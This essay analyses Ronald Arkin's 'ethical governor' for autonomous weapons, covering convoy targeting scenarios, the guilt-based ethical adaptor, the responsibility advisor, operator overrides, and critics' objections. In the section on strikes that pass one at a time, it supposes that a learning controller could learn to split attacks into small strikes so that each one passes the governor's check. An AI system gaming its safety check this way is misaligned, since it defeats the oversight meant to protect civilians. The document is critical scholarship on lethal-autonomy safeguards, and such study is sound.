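A bomb dropped directly on the convoy would damage the hospital, which a law-of-war rule forbids. The estimator therefore tries other release points that would land the bomb elsewhere.

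It can do this because the bomb's combatant damage radius is twice its structural damage radius. Arkin and colleagues don't state the distances on their map, but if the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi were each 300 feet from the convoy, a direct hit would put both buildings within the 500-foot radius of structural damage. If the bomb instead landed 300 feet east and 300 feet south of the convoy, each building would be about 670 feet from the blast and would remain standing. The convoy would be about 420 feet away, well within the 1,000-foot radius for combatants. The taxi would be only 300 feet away, because moving the blast away from the buildings also moves it towards the southern side, where the taxi is.

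The prototype found a release point that left both buildings undamaged and kept expected noncombatant casualties low. No release point was free of risk to noncombatants, and the taxi's occupants might die. A rating of 2 permits low collateral damage, so the governor approved the attack.

By the same figures, the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to neutralise it. Anyone within 1,000 feet of the convoy is then at most 2,000 feet from the blast, which is the radius for noncombatant casualties. If the hospital and apartments were as close as in the example above, their occupants would be inside the danger area at any release point that neutralised the convoy, yet the published result counts only the taxi. Either the buildings stood farther away, or the estimator treats people as safe if their building is undamaged, which could miss injuries from broken windows.

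The two buildings also have different kinds of protection. A prohibition covers the hospital, so the governor would reject any release point that damaged it, however important the convoy was. The apartment building's protection in the report depends on the necessity rating that somebody assigned to the convoy. That rating allows only limited collateral damage, but if it were 5 and every useful release point damaged the apartments, the table would permit the attack.

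A higher rating would make no difference in the case the team ran. The estimator always keeps the release point with the least carnage, so it would choose the same bomb and the same point at a rating of 3, 4 or 5. The rating sets how much harm the governor allows from that weapon's best release point, so it matters only when even that point would cause serious harm.

### The same convoy with a rating of 1

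Lowering the rating by one does change the result. Arkin and colleagues did not run this version, but its result follows from their table, weapon figures and algorithm.

The attack may no longer get as far as the estimator. According to the report, the obligation to engage convoys held "at this level of military necessity", which suggests that it might not hold at a lower level. If it doesn't, the governor blocks the attack at the third test. Suppose that the obligation still applies.

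The estimator again starts with the GBU-12 and finds the same best release point, with the same possible deaths in the taxi. A rating of 1 forbids low collateral damage, so the estimator needs a release point that harms nobody. No such point exists for this bomb, as the team has already reported, so the estimator moves down to the Hellfire.

A Hellfire endangers noncombatants only within 20 feet of where it lands. If the taxi is farther than that from the vehicles, the missile can hit the convoy without collateral damage, and the governor approves the attack. The people in the taxi survive, but the chance of neutralising the convoy falls from 90% to 20%. The aircraft has four missiles. If the controller proposed four attacks in a row, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. If every useful missile shot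 endangered the taxi, the estimator would have no weapon left to select and the governor would block the attack.

The harmless missile was on the aircraft in the original scenario too. At a rating of 2, the estimator never evaluated it, because it stops at the first weapon whose best release point causes an acceptable amount of harm. It minimises harm for each weapon in turn, not across all the weapons. It therefore selected a weapon that might kill someone in the taxi, although a less effective one would probably have spared everyone.

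This fits poorly with the principle of double intention, which the algorithm is supposed to apply. The principle asks attackers to give something up to spare civilians. A robot has nothing to fear, so the obvious thing for it to give up is some chance of success, and the prototype does so only when the necessity table requires it. Arkin and colleagues argue that their approach evaluates more options than a typical soldier would consider. That is plausible for release points, since few soldiers could compare hundreds of them in a moment. But a soldier might also think of waiting for the taxi to leave, an option the estimator doesn't include in its search.

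A reasonable reply is that an attack with a 20% chance of success may be worse than no attack. It can alert the convoy, and a missile that misses may land somewhere unexpected. A better search could set a minimum chance of success and then choose the least harmful weapon that meets it. Somebody would have to choose that minimum, which would be another number that the law doesn't specify.

### What the simulation tested

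According to Arkin's final report to the army, the simulations were meant to evaluate whether the governor was feasible. They show that it is, in that the rules can be written in a form a program can evaluate, the components pass the right information to each other, and the program can both block and modify attacks. The project also published a video of the governor at work and another of its operator interface.

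Both scenarios assume that perception identifies enemy forces correctly, which is the hardest part of the job. For the demonstration, the team set the controller to attack every enemy the aircraft identified, though they thought a robot in actual use would probably have ethical limits built into its controller as well. This setting helps test whether the governor can withhold force, because the controller proposes attacks that any sensible officer would reject. But every target it proposed was a real combatant, so the results cannot show what the governor would do if perception labelled a wedding party as a muster.

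If the wedding takes place inside a kill zone and far from any landmark, the false label would probably produce "target is discriminated" and "target is a muster", and no prohibition would apply. If the orders require attacks on musters, the attack passes the third test, and the estimator then looks for a release point that spares noncombatants. It would not count the guests as noncombatants, because the perception system has already classified them as soldiers. Critics of the governor later emphasized this dependence on its inputs.

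The report gives no error rates for labels or damage estimates. It describes two scenarios out of a series and gives no figures for how often the governor blocked a lawful attack or approved an unlawful one. The team did not compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations, so the results provide no direct evidence for Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than people. Arkin acknowledged the uncertainty in his later case for ethical autonomy, writing that it was "too early to tell whether this venture will be successful".

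### In what sense the governor only suppresses

As in the 2007 design, the prototype never starts an attack, so the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" has no effect unless the controller proposes one. Arkin's 2007 definition and a comment in the 2009 algorithm both describe an obligation as a rule that requires a lethal response. In the running program, however, an obligation only allows a proposal to go on to the proportionality test, which the proposal may still fail.

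Arkin and colleagues describe the governor's task as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding a response that meets a set of conditions. Here, the response must meet the obligations without violating any prohibition. The prototype does not look for convoys to attack, although a program could in principle solve the problem that way. Its search begins only after the controller has proposed an attack and the interpreter has approved it, and it looks for a way to carry out that attack.

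Calling the design suppression-only still needs qualification, because the governor also selects the weapon and the release point. In the convoy scenario, the controller supplies only a command to engage. The governor selects a GBU-12 and a release point at which the hospital would survive but the taxi might not.

The published algorithm prevents the governor from choosing to attack, but allows it to increase the force of an attack that the controller has proposed. The search takes the target, its necessity rating and the setting as inputs, but not the proposed weapon, and it starts with the most effective weapon available. If the controller had proposed a Hellfire, the governor could have replaced it with a 500-pound bomb, provided that the harm was acceptable for a necessity rating of 2. Neither scenario shows this, and a programmer could prevent it by starting the search at the proposed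 weapon and allowing it to move only to less powerful ones.

### The 2012 version

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor again, with small changes that bring the description closer to the program. The 2009 report's formal statement of the governor's role mentions only replacing an unethical lethal response with the null response, ∅. This was narrower than the 2007 design, which also allowed a permissible substitute, and narrower than what the prototype did. The 2012 version adds that the governor may replace the response with "an alternative ethically acceptable response".

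The other change corrects the main algorithm. In the 2009 version, an instruction to engage the target comes directly after the line that optimises proportionality. Taken literally, this means the robot would fire even if the estimator had found no acceptable weapon. The 2009 text makes clear that the governor blocks the attack in that case, so this looks like an omission in the summary rather than a fault in the program. The 2012 algorithm adds a separate branch in which the robot does not engage and continues its mission if proportionality cannot be achieved.

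Arkin and colleagues also explain more openly that the governor mixes two kinds of ethics. The prohibitions are deontological: they protect certain people and property whatever the benefits of attacking them. The proportionality calculation is utilitarian because it weighs the total harm against the value of the target. In the convoy scenario, a prohibition protects the hospital, while damage to the apartment building counts as harm in the proportionality calculation.

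In 2009 the team called accurate discrimination in the fog of war a "major assumption" of the research. They kept the assumption in 2012 but added that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected machines to eventually surpass people at it.

The 2012 paper also describes a scenario in which the governor underestimates the damage from a strike. A simulated unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit after the governor estimates no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The target was a real enemy and the attack had passed every test. The governor's role ended when the helicopter released the bomb, so any response to the mistake has to come from another part of the robot.

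## 2007 to 2012: the parts meant to constrain the controller and the operator

The ethical adaptor responds to the helicopter's mistake by taking weapons away from a robot after its strikes do more damage than the governor forecast. Arkin designed two other components to go with the governor. The responsibility advisor questions the operator before a mission and records that the operator accepts responsibility. Only ethical behavioural control would change what the controller proposes, by building the rules into it so that it proposed only acceptable attacks. Arkin's laboratory does not appear to have built this component.

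### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and colleagues modelled the adaptor on guilt, which psychologists treat as an emotion people feel about a particular act and which pushes them to behave differently afterwards. In the program, guilt is only a number, and the team does not claim that the robot feels anything. In Arkin's opinion survey, 49% of respondents thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, while 75% were against anger.

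The number can only go up during a mission. It rises when people criticise the robot's conduct, or when the robot finds that a strike did more harm than expected. After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors, reports from troops on the ground and any other intelligence. It then compares the result with the governor's forecast, separately for noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Guilt rises if, for any type of damage i,

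d<sub>i</sub> − d̂<sub>i</sub> > t<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the observed damage, d̂<sub>i</sub> the forecast and t<sub>i</sub> a tolerance. If the tolerance for noncombatant casualties is zero, one unforeseen death is enough.

The size of the increase comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in a given situation. The adaptor uses the same quantities to calculate an amount:

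Guilt = a(β − θ), where β = σ<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub>β<sub>2</sub> + σ<sub>3</sub>β<sub>3</sub> + σ<sub>4</sub>β<sub>4</sub> + τ

Each of the four numbered β terms measures one kind of harm, and each σ is its weight. The threshold θ is fixed for each robot at the start of the mission, and τ here is the operator's input. The scaling factor a was 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same mistake adds less guilt on a more important mission. The team chose the weights arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works:

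| Kind of harm | Weight (σ) |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

As the total rises, the adaptor switches off one class of weapons after another, starting with the most destructive, which has the lowest threshold. At a maximum value, which was 100 in the simulation, it switches off all weapons. In the 2007 notation, P<sub>l-ethical</sub> becomes the empty set, so no lethal response counts as ethical. The robot can stay in the field for reconnaissance.

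The simulated helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium necessity. The first bomb killed two civilians and damaged a building, which the adaptor treated as one level worse than forecast on each count:

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The calculation omits θ and τ, in effect setting them to zero, and treats zero times infinity as zero. The total was above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switched them off. In the second kill zone, the helicopter had to use its Hellfires, which also caused more noncombatant casualties than the governor had forecast. The total reached 100, and the adaptor switched off all the weapons.

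The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points from the first strike, and the faulty forecast accounts for the rest. If a strike killed ten civilians exactly as forecast, the robot's self-assessment would add no guilt. Arkin and colleagues intended this because they wanted guilt to follow only from unintended effects. The rule is a sensible way to catch an unreliable damage estimator, but it is a poor measure of harm. Without the extra points for bad forecasts, 134 civilians would have to die on this mission before the total passed 100, whereas a single friendly casualty would disarm the robot at once.

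The calculation also doesn't quite match the definitions, which apply the weights of 50 and 25 to harm beyond what the target's military necessity allows. The governor's 2009 table allows low collateral damage for a medium rating, and the team describes the damage here as low. By that table, neither weight would apply, the first strike would add 1.5 points, and the bombs would probably have stayed available. The program seems to have counted harm beyond the forecast instead.

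The scaling factor also makes a strike count for less when the mission is more necessary. A strike like the first one would add 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. The robot could make the same mistake three times on a high-necessity mission before the adaptor disarmed it, but only twice on a low-necessity one.

The adaptor limits which weapons the robot can use on the next target but does not change how the controller chooses targets. Both strikes in the simulation were against real enemies, but if perception labelled a wedding party as a gathering of troops, the robot's own damage assessment might count the dead guests as combatants and find nothing unexpected. The adaptor would then depend on a report of the deaths from someone on the ground, as happened after the first strike in the simulation, or on criticism from the operator.

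Arkin and colleagues planned a review after the mission that would examine why the guilt had built up and could add new prohibitions to the robot's rules, but they had not implemented it by 2012. The adaptor they did implement can make a robot's later mistakes smaller and eventually stop it firing, but it cannot detect that the map was wrong or that the perception system confuses weddings with musters. The team's reasonable but limited defence is that a robot able to stop using its weapons after unforeseen harm is better than one without that ability. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add emotions such as compassion and remorse, mainly for robots that look after children or elderly people.

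### The responsibility advisor

The advisor is partly a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because somebody must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander. In their report on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem can be solved if named people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage. These people include whoever writes the rules of engagement, whoever translates them into code, and the operator who sends the robot out.

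The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The program checks these against a stand-in for the military's information network.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language, along with cases from the news that raise similar ethical questions. The operator has to accept each one.
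4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. It makes sense to spend more of the operator's time on obligations, because the robot cannot fire without one.

The design requires explanations as well as a list of orders. These must show how somebody established military necessity, how the robot decides who is a combatant, and how it will choose a proportionate response. Of all Arkin's components, this one comes closest to showing a person the targeting judgment. But the operator sees the explanations before take-off, when there is no target yet. They can accept "Enemy convoys must be engaged" and the method for recognising a convoy, but they have no say in whether three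 trucks the robot finds an hour later are a convoy.

The operator accepts a rule's plain-text description, but the governor runs its logical form, and the two can differ. In the cultural property rule, the mismatch is harmless to civilians, but a mismatch in an obligation might not be. Arkin and colleagues hold each rule's developer responsible for its wording and call for verification and testing before anyone uses the rule in the field.

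They tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user on two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery, based on the US military's 2006 decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The advisor presented the user with the obligation to fire on the targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other mission was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew attacking three men who had a roadside bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and was then instructed to kill him. For this mission, the advisor presented the user with the duties owed to prisoners.

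So the program displays the right text, but operators may not take it in. The team was still running experiments on whether the advice made people follow the laws of war more closely.

Arkin and colleagues discuss Andreas Matthias's argument that it is unfair to blame the operator of a learning machine, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. Their answer is to keep opaque kinds of machine learning out of the ethical components. The adaptor may change the rules only between missions, and the advisor must explain any change to the operator. They argue that this leaves the robot's beliefs open to inspection and returns responsibility to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. This works well for the rules, but the label "combatant" comes from the perception system, which is not one of the ethical components. If that system learned to recognise combatants from examples,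 the operator would be accepting responsibility for a judgment whose basis nobody could inspect.

### Overriding the governor

The advisor also manages operator overrides, which work in both directions. An operator can stop the robot from firing when the governor has given permission, or allow it to fire when the governor has refused. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's setting and the operator's override with an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

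PTF<sub>final</sub> = PTF<sub>governor</sub> ⊕ override

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | No | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

The two kinds of override need very different authorisation. A single operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without reading any explanation first. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop.

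Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, have to agree to allow an attack that the governor has blocked. Each sends a separate coded message, and neither message may originate on the robot. The operator has to read an explanation of every prohibition the attack would break and tick each one off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. If the attack still breaks a rule when the operator pulls the trigger, the system displays a warning, and the operator has to pull the trigger again.

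Using an exclusive OR for the override is risky, because it reverses the governor's setting whenever the override is on. Suppose an operator stops an attack on a convoy, and the override stays on. The convoy then parks beside a school, and the governor, which recomputes its evidence for every proposal, changes its setting to "do not fire". The override reverses that too, so the robot can fire. The written procedure would presumably prevent this, since it requires two people for any change towards firing and describes the emergency stop as setting permission to false. Two separate switches would be safer, with the stop switch always taking priority.

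Arkin can claim that the governor prevents any attack that fails its tests only if the operator cannot override it in favour of firing. With such an override, the governor can only delay the attack, warn the people ordering it and leave a record. The operator may also be doing more than approving the controller's proposal, because Arkin and colleagues say that in this case the operator "commands system to fire". The governor still cannot start an attack, but a person can use the robot to start one that the governor would have stopped.

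Arkin and colleagues accept this consequence. They say the override turns the robot from an autonomous agent into an extension of the soldier, and the people who ordered the override take on all the responsibility. Respondents to the opinion survey made a similar distinction, blaming a robot's designer 31% less for its mistakes when a soldier controlled it directly than when it was autonomous.

The team still generally advises against using the override, and suggests that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". The system could then "only err on the side of not firing". Omitting the override would stop operators from causing a wrongful strike by overruling the governor, but the governor could still permit one. Nobody overrode it before the helicopter's first strike, and two civilians died because the damage forecast was wrong.

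Operators can also override the adaptor if they accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. In the 2012 demonstration, an operator starts such an override after the adaptor has switched off the weapons. An operator could therefore rearm a robot that had disarmed after two bad strikes, during the same mission and before anyone had worked out what went wrong.

### Rules inside the controller

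Ethical behavioural control, Arkin's third remedy for unethical responses, would work earlier than any of these, while the controller is forming its response. An ordinary attack behaviour might fire on any confidently labelled combatant. With the rules built in, it would fire only if the combatant was inside a kill zone and away from protected places. Otherwise it would do nothing, or perhaps move the aircraft to get a better view.

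This would have suited the 2009 scenarios, in which the controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. An unlawful attack would also have to get past two checks instead of one. If, to take invented figures, the controller let through 5% of unlawful attacks and the governor let through 5% of those, 0.25% would go ahead. This calculation works only if the two checks fail independently. They probably won't when the cause is a wrong label, because the controller and the governor both rely on the label.

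So ethical behavioural control could make the controller more selective about which enemies are worth attacking, but it would still rely on perception to identify enemies.

There is little sign that this part got beyond a proposal. The publisher's summary of Arkin's 2009 book includes "behavioral design that incorporates ethical constraints from the onset" among the design recommendations. Arkin and Briggs's 2010 course slides list it as a component of the architecture and present it as a set of initial thoughts. In 2012 the team still referred readers to the earlier publications for details.

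Arkin's final report to the army is unclear about whether ethical behavioural control was implemented. It says the project completed the "design, development and implementation of the ethical architecture", which seems to cover all four components, but its stage-by-stage account of the work leaves this one out. The demonstration videos cover only the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, and the project's publication list has a separate paper on each of those three but none on ethical behavioural control. Someone in the laboratory may still have tried it, but the researchers filmed every other component and would probably have mentioned a working version of this one.

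The override in favour of firing also seems to have gone largely unimplemented. The 2009 report describes the advisor as "partially implemented", and its account of the software covers only the five steps before the mission. It presents the two-person authorisation as a design and reports no test of it.

In the implemented software, the advisor was therefore the only ethical check before the controller made a proposal, and it checked only whether the operator had accepted the rules. The adaptor could reduce the weapons available for the next attack, but only after a strike had gone wrong. While the robot was in the air, no component apart from the governor checked the controller's choice of target.

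## The critics' case: is the targeting judgment left unexamined?

Critics doubt that the governor checks the choice of target in any way that matters. It learns about the target from the same perception system as the controller, takes its values from whoever prepared the mission, and judges each strike separately. Some philosophers also argue that comparing an act with a list of rules is no substitute for moral judgment. Each complaint needs its own answer, because a better camera might save some civilians who would otherwise be misidentified but would not address the philosophers' objection.

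### A mislabelled civilian passes both checks

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, was among the first to press the problem of identification. Human Rights Watch made it central to *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Both doubt that machines can reliably tell civilians from fighters, especially in wars where the fighters wear no uniform. If the perception system labels a farmer as a combatant, that label leads the controller to propose an attack and the governor to accept him as a target.

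In the prototype, the controller proposed attacking every enemy that the perception system had identified with enough certainty. The governor's first test also required this identification, so a proposal from that controller could fail the test only if the certainty changed between the two steps.

How much protection the governor adds depends on how many errors it shares with the controller. Suppose a controller proposes 1,000 attacks, and in 50 of them the target is really a civilian. The governor catches 90% of the errors it has some separate means of noticing, and none of the errors it shares with the controller. If s is the proportion of shared errors, the number of wrongful attacks that get through is:

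50 × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)] = 5 + 45s

| Errors shared with the controller | Approved, if the governor catches 90% of the rest | Approved, if it catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| 80% | 41 | 40.1 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

If the governor shares 80% of the controller's errors, 41 of the 50 wrongful attacks go ahead. Improving the governor's own tests from 90% to 99% prevents less than one more attack. Giving it separate information, so that it shares only 60% of the errors, prevents nine more. To stop even half of the wrongful attacks, the governor would have to share fewer than 44% of the controller's errors.

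These inputs are all invented, but the prototype's evidence gives some idea of which errors the two components share. Apart from the target's label, most of the governor's information is about places, such as the edges of the kill zone and the positions of landmarks and hospitals. It can therefore withhold fire on a mislabelled farmer if he is standing beside a mosque. If he is in an open field inside the kill zone, the governor has little information except the label. Building the rules into the controller as well, as Arkin proposed, would add another check that relies on the same label.

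Arkin's design addresses doubtful labels with a certainty threshold. How well the threshold works depends on whether the perception system is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95% of the labels it assigns with 95% certainty are correct. With a 95% threshold, a calibrated system would on average be wrong about at most one target in 20, which gives the 50 in 1,000 above. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut that to 10 in 1,000, but the robot would also withhold force against more real enemies.

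Engineers measure calibration on test data, which may not resemble a war. When fighters dress as farmers, a system tested on men in uniform may mistake a farmer for a fighter with 99% certainty. A threshold filters out only the errors that the system is unsure about, so confident errors pass through both the controller and the governor.

Outside intelligence is a more promising reply, because it could give the governor information the controller lacks. Suppose the perception system assigns a 95% probability that a group of men are fighters, which is odds of 19 to 1. Then a report of a wedding in the same village arrives, and such a report is 20 times as likely if the men are guests as if they are fighters. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 19 to 20, a probability of about 49%, and the governor blocks the attack.

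A report that confirms the label calls for more caution. An analyst watching the robot's own video may repeat the robot's mistake, and the report would then make the governor more certain based on the same video. This reply also applies only to a governor that Arkin's team had not yet built, since they had not settled on a method for updating the labels.

The argument that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself also doesn't address confident mistakes. The robot can circle for another minute and look again if its label is at 80%, but it has no reason to wait if a wrong label is at 99%. Waiting can also reduce the military advantage of using robots. In the same article that makes the case for patience, Arkin lists "faster target engagement" among their military benefits.

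In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an extreme example of that pressure. One combat robot uses the muzzle flash to detect where a shot came from and fires back at that spot. If a person first had to consider whether returning fire was right, the enemy would have moved on. Matthias concludes that the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to approve each shot, is a diversion to reassure the public.

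That claim is too strong for an aircraft that can follow a convoy for an hour. A person watching the same video may at least make different mistakes from a program. An operator who caught half of the 41 wrongful attacks in the example would prevent about 20, far more than any improvement to the governor's own rules could. But Matthias also thinks armies arrange things so that the operator has no interest in contradicting the machine, and an operator who has watched it be right 19 times out of 20 may well stop looking closely.

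Arkin's best reply is to compare the robot with soldiers. If soldiers in the same 1,000 situations would have killed 80 civilians by mistake, a robot that kills 41 is an improvement, however little its governor contributed. The shared errors show that the governor adds less protection than a second opinion should, but somebody would have to measure both the robot and soldiers to know whether the robot is worse.

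Arkin's own evidence is mostly about misconduct. In the Iraq survey, 17% of the soldiers and marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, an attitude that a robot need not have. He also lists twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from the writer Hugo Slim, and calls these forms of thinking "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". That is true of most of them, including revenge, looting and genocidal hatred. But machines can also have accidents, and one of the twelve reasons is reluctant killing through error or accident.

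Surrender is especially hard to perceive, because a person's legal status changes while they wear the same uniform and perhaps still carry the same rifle. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whose argument about responsibility Arkin had tried to answer, examined the problem of recognizing surrender, which had received almost no discussion in the published literature.

People have surrendered to robots, as Marchant, Allenby and colleagues describe in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Pioneer drone was checking the damage from a battleship's shells when several Iraqis on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to it. The drone was unarmed, and the people watching its video could work out what the flags meant.

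An autonomous aircraft would have to recognise a surrender by itself. Arkin's algorithm has a step for taking prisoners, but the program reaches it only after a prohibition has blocked the attack, and a prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered can apply only if the robot has recognised that they have. If the perception system detects a gathering of combatants but not the flags signalling surrender, the step for taking prisoners never runs.

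Replacing the governor with a component that generated its own attacks would not solve these problems. That component would also have to identify combatants, and if it used the same perception system, it would attack the same farmer. A second source of information about the target would help, perhaps with different sensors or training data, but designers could supply that to a governor just as easily.

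### Values set before the robot sees the target

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, argues that applying the laws of war to a particular attack takes legal judgment, which people should not hand over to a program. The governor's proportionality test illustrates his concern, because people have done most of the judging before the test runs, by writing the obligations, rating the target and filling in the table of acceptable damage.

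The convoy in the 2009 scenario was rated 2 because nobody knew of any high-priority targets in the mission area. The rating therefore reflected what planners expected to be there. Unless somebody changed it, it would stay at 2 whether the convoy was carrying the enemy's commanding general or a few dozen conscripts on their way home. But proportionality depends on the military advantage of the particular attack, which would differ between those two cases.

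Arkin's general reply is that named people accept responsibility for what they give the robot. Human commanders also work with values other people supply. An officer who approves an air strike usually relies on a target list and a staff estimate of casualties, and may never see the convoy. A written rating of 2 at least gives an investigator something to question afterwards, unlike a commander's unspoken sense of what a convoy is worth.

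But the officer can notice that the estimate makes no sense for this convoy and ask for another. The governor has no test for that. It re-examines whether the attack is acceptable at a rating of 2, but it uses the 2 without checking it.

Matthias worries more about who supplies the values. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that the comparison with Watt's governor hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, which the governor helps it do, but an army buys an armed robot to defeat an enemy, and a component that withholds fire can get in the way. Matthias holds that this clash makes the form of control Arkin proposed impossible to carry out effectively.

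Matthias argues in his interview with Reisener and Lehr that morality is meant to let people decide impartially, but an impartial rule will sometimes favour the enemy. An army that writes its own rules will therefore choose an interpretation that favours its own side. He says a closed circle of officers draws up the rules of engagement without democratic control, and only a few developers know what the code will do. The enemy has an obvious interest in moral treatment but cannot inspect the program. Matthias, who spent more than a decade as a software developer, wants independent third parties to build such moral components and the public to be able to read all of the code.

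"Impossible" is too strong, since armies sometimes restrain themselves for their own benefit. Arkin mentions the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the effect of such atrocities on public opinion and troop morale. An army that wants to avoid another My Lai has a reason to buy a governor and leave it switched on.

Still, much of the evidence in Arkin's article supports Matthias. Just under 10% of the soldiers and marines in the Iraq survey said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Arkin also cites an account of combat commanders in Vietnam who saw the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic".

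Arkin lists possible explanations for war crimes, and a robot would remove several of them, including the desire for revenge, frustration, the youth of the troops and pleasure in killing. But the list also includes unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count, which can lead to war crimes even when no soldier is angry. A headquarters under pressure for a high body count can raise the necessity rating from 2 to 3 or write a broader obligation, and the governor will apply the new rating or obligation exactly as it applied the old one.

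Matthias also argues that rules of engagement contradict each other and so cannot serve as binding instructions. His example comes from the rules for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying within enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering any aircraft under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, including airliners.

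This example is a weaker objection than he thinks. Arkin's prohibitions override everything else, so the rule protecting civilian objects would prevail. The rule about aircraft also only makes a target legitimate, and the governor doesn't permit force without an obligation to attack. The airliner would be in danger if the robot misidentified it as a military aircraft and had orders to attack military aircraft. The crew of the USS Vincennes made that kind of mistake in 1988, and it had nothing to do with contradictory rules.

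A robot that generated its own attacks would depend even more on values supplied to it. It would have to rank three convoys to choose between them, and it would need a value for flying on to decide whether to attack at all. The governor needs neither the ranking nor that value. Asaro and Matthias's objection is strongest against the governor's obligations and proportionality test. It is weaker against the prohibitions, which don't depend on the necessity rating and come mostly from treaties anyone can read.

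### Strikes that pass one at a time

The governor recomputes its evidence for every proposal, and the published algorithm keeps no running total of the harm it has approved. At a rating of 2, which allows low but not medium collateral damage, it can therefore approve two strikes that each cause low damage but together cause medium damage. Arkin conceded this gap in 2007.

Even with a single target, the governor can approve a series of shots one at a time that it would refuse as a single proposal. Suppose each Hellfire missile fired at the convoy has a 10% chance of killing somebody in the taxi, and the estimator classes that as low damage. If the controller proposes firing the aircraft's four missiles one after another, the governor can approve each of them. The chance that at least one kills somebody in the taxi is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. If the estimator classes 34% as medium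 damage, the governor would refuse a single proposal to fire all four.

So the decision depends on how the controller divides the attack. The governor also counts the convoy's military value again for each missile, although the robot can destroy the convoy only once. The prototype's controller followed a fixed instruction to attack, but a controller that learned from the governor's refusals could learn to split its attacks because the governor permits small ones.

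The obvious fix is to add up the harm and compare the total with the limit. This would work reasonably well for repeated shots at one target, but with several targets the necessity ratings cause a problem, because they only rank targets by importance. If the aircraft attacks two convoys, each rated 2, the total harm may be medium, but the army has also destroyed two convoys, and the ratings can't show whether together they are worth a 3, a 4 or still a 2. If the limit stayed the same throughout a long mission, the robot would eventually have to stop attacking, even if every attack was lawful.

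Lawyers face a similar question about where one attack ends and the next begins. When the United Kingdom ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack considered as a whole, not only from its separate parts. If a commander may count the gains from a whole operation, it seems fair to count all its civilian harm too. A governor could make that calculation only if someone specified which strikes belonged to the same operation.

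The ethical adaptor mainly totals harm that exceeds the forecast, so it helps little when both strikes go exactly as predicted.

The gap is wider for sequences that include nonlethal actions, because the governor does not check those. Suppose a ground robot parks across a road to stop an enemy truck, and a bus pulls up behind the truck. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor may take account of the passengers and choose a smaller weapon or refuse. But it did not check the roadblock that brought the bus within range of the blast. A low pass by a robot aircraft could also make a group of men run, and its perception system might then treat the running as a sign of hostility, even though the robot's own unchecked manoeuvre caused it.

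A design that can generate actions could avoid this objection more plausibly than the others. A planner that compares whole courses of action could weigh four missiles against one bomb, or against waiting ten minutes for the taxi to leave. It would have to predict what people will do in those ten minutes, and it would still need some value for the total harm. From 2013 onwards, researchers proposed designs that choose actions as well as block them. A governor could make some of the same comparisons if it received the controller's whole plan, but Arkin's receives only the next action.

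### Applying a rule and judging a killing

Some philosophers would still object if the perception system never made mistakes, the orders were sensible and the governor kept a running total. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what a good soldier would do.

In the 2009 funeral scenario, one commander might call off the strike out of respect for the mourners, and another to avoid bad press. The prototype called it off because its evidence included a cultural landmark. The same people survive in all three cases, so anyone who cares only about results has no reason to prefer one to another. The objection also depends on believing that a decision to kill people should come from somebody who understands what killing them means.

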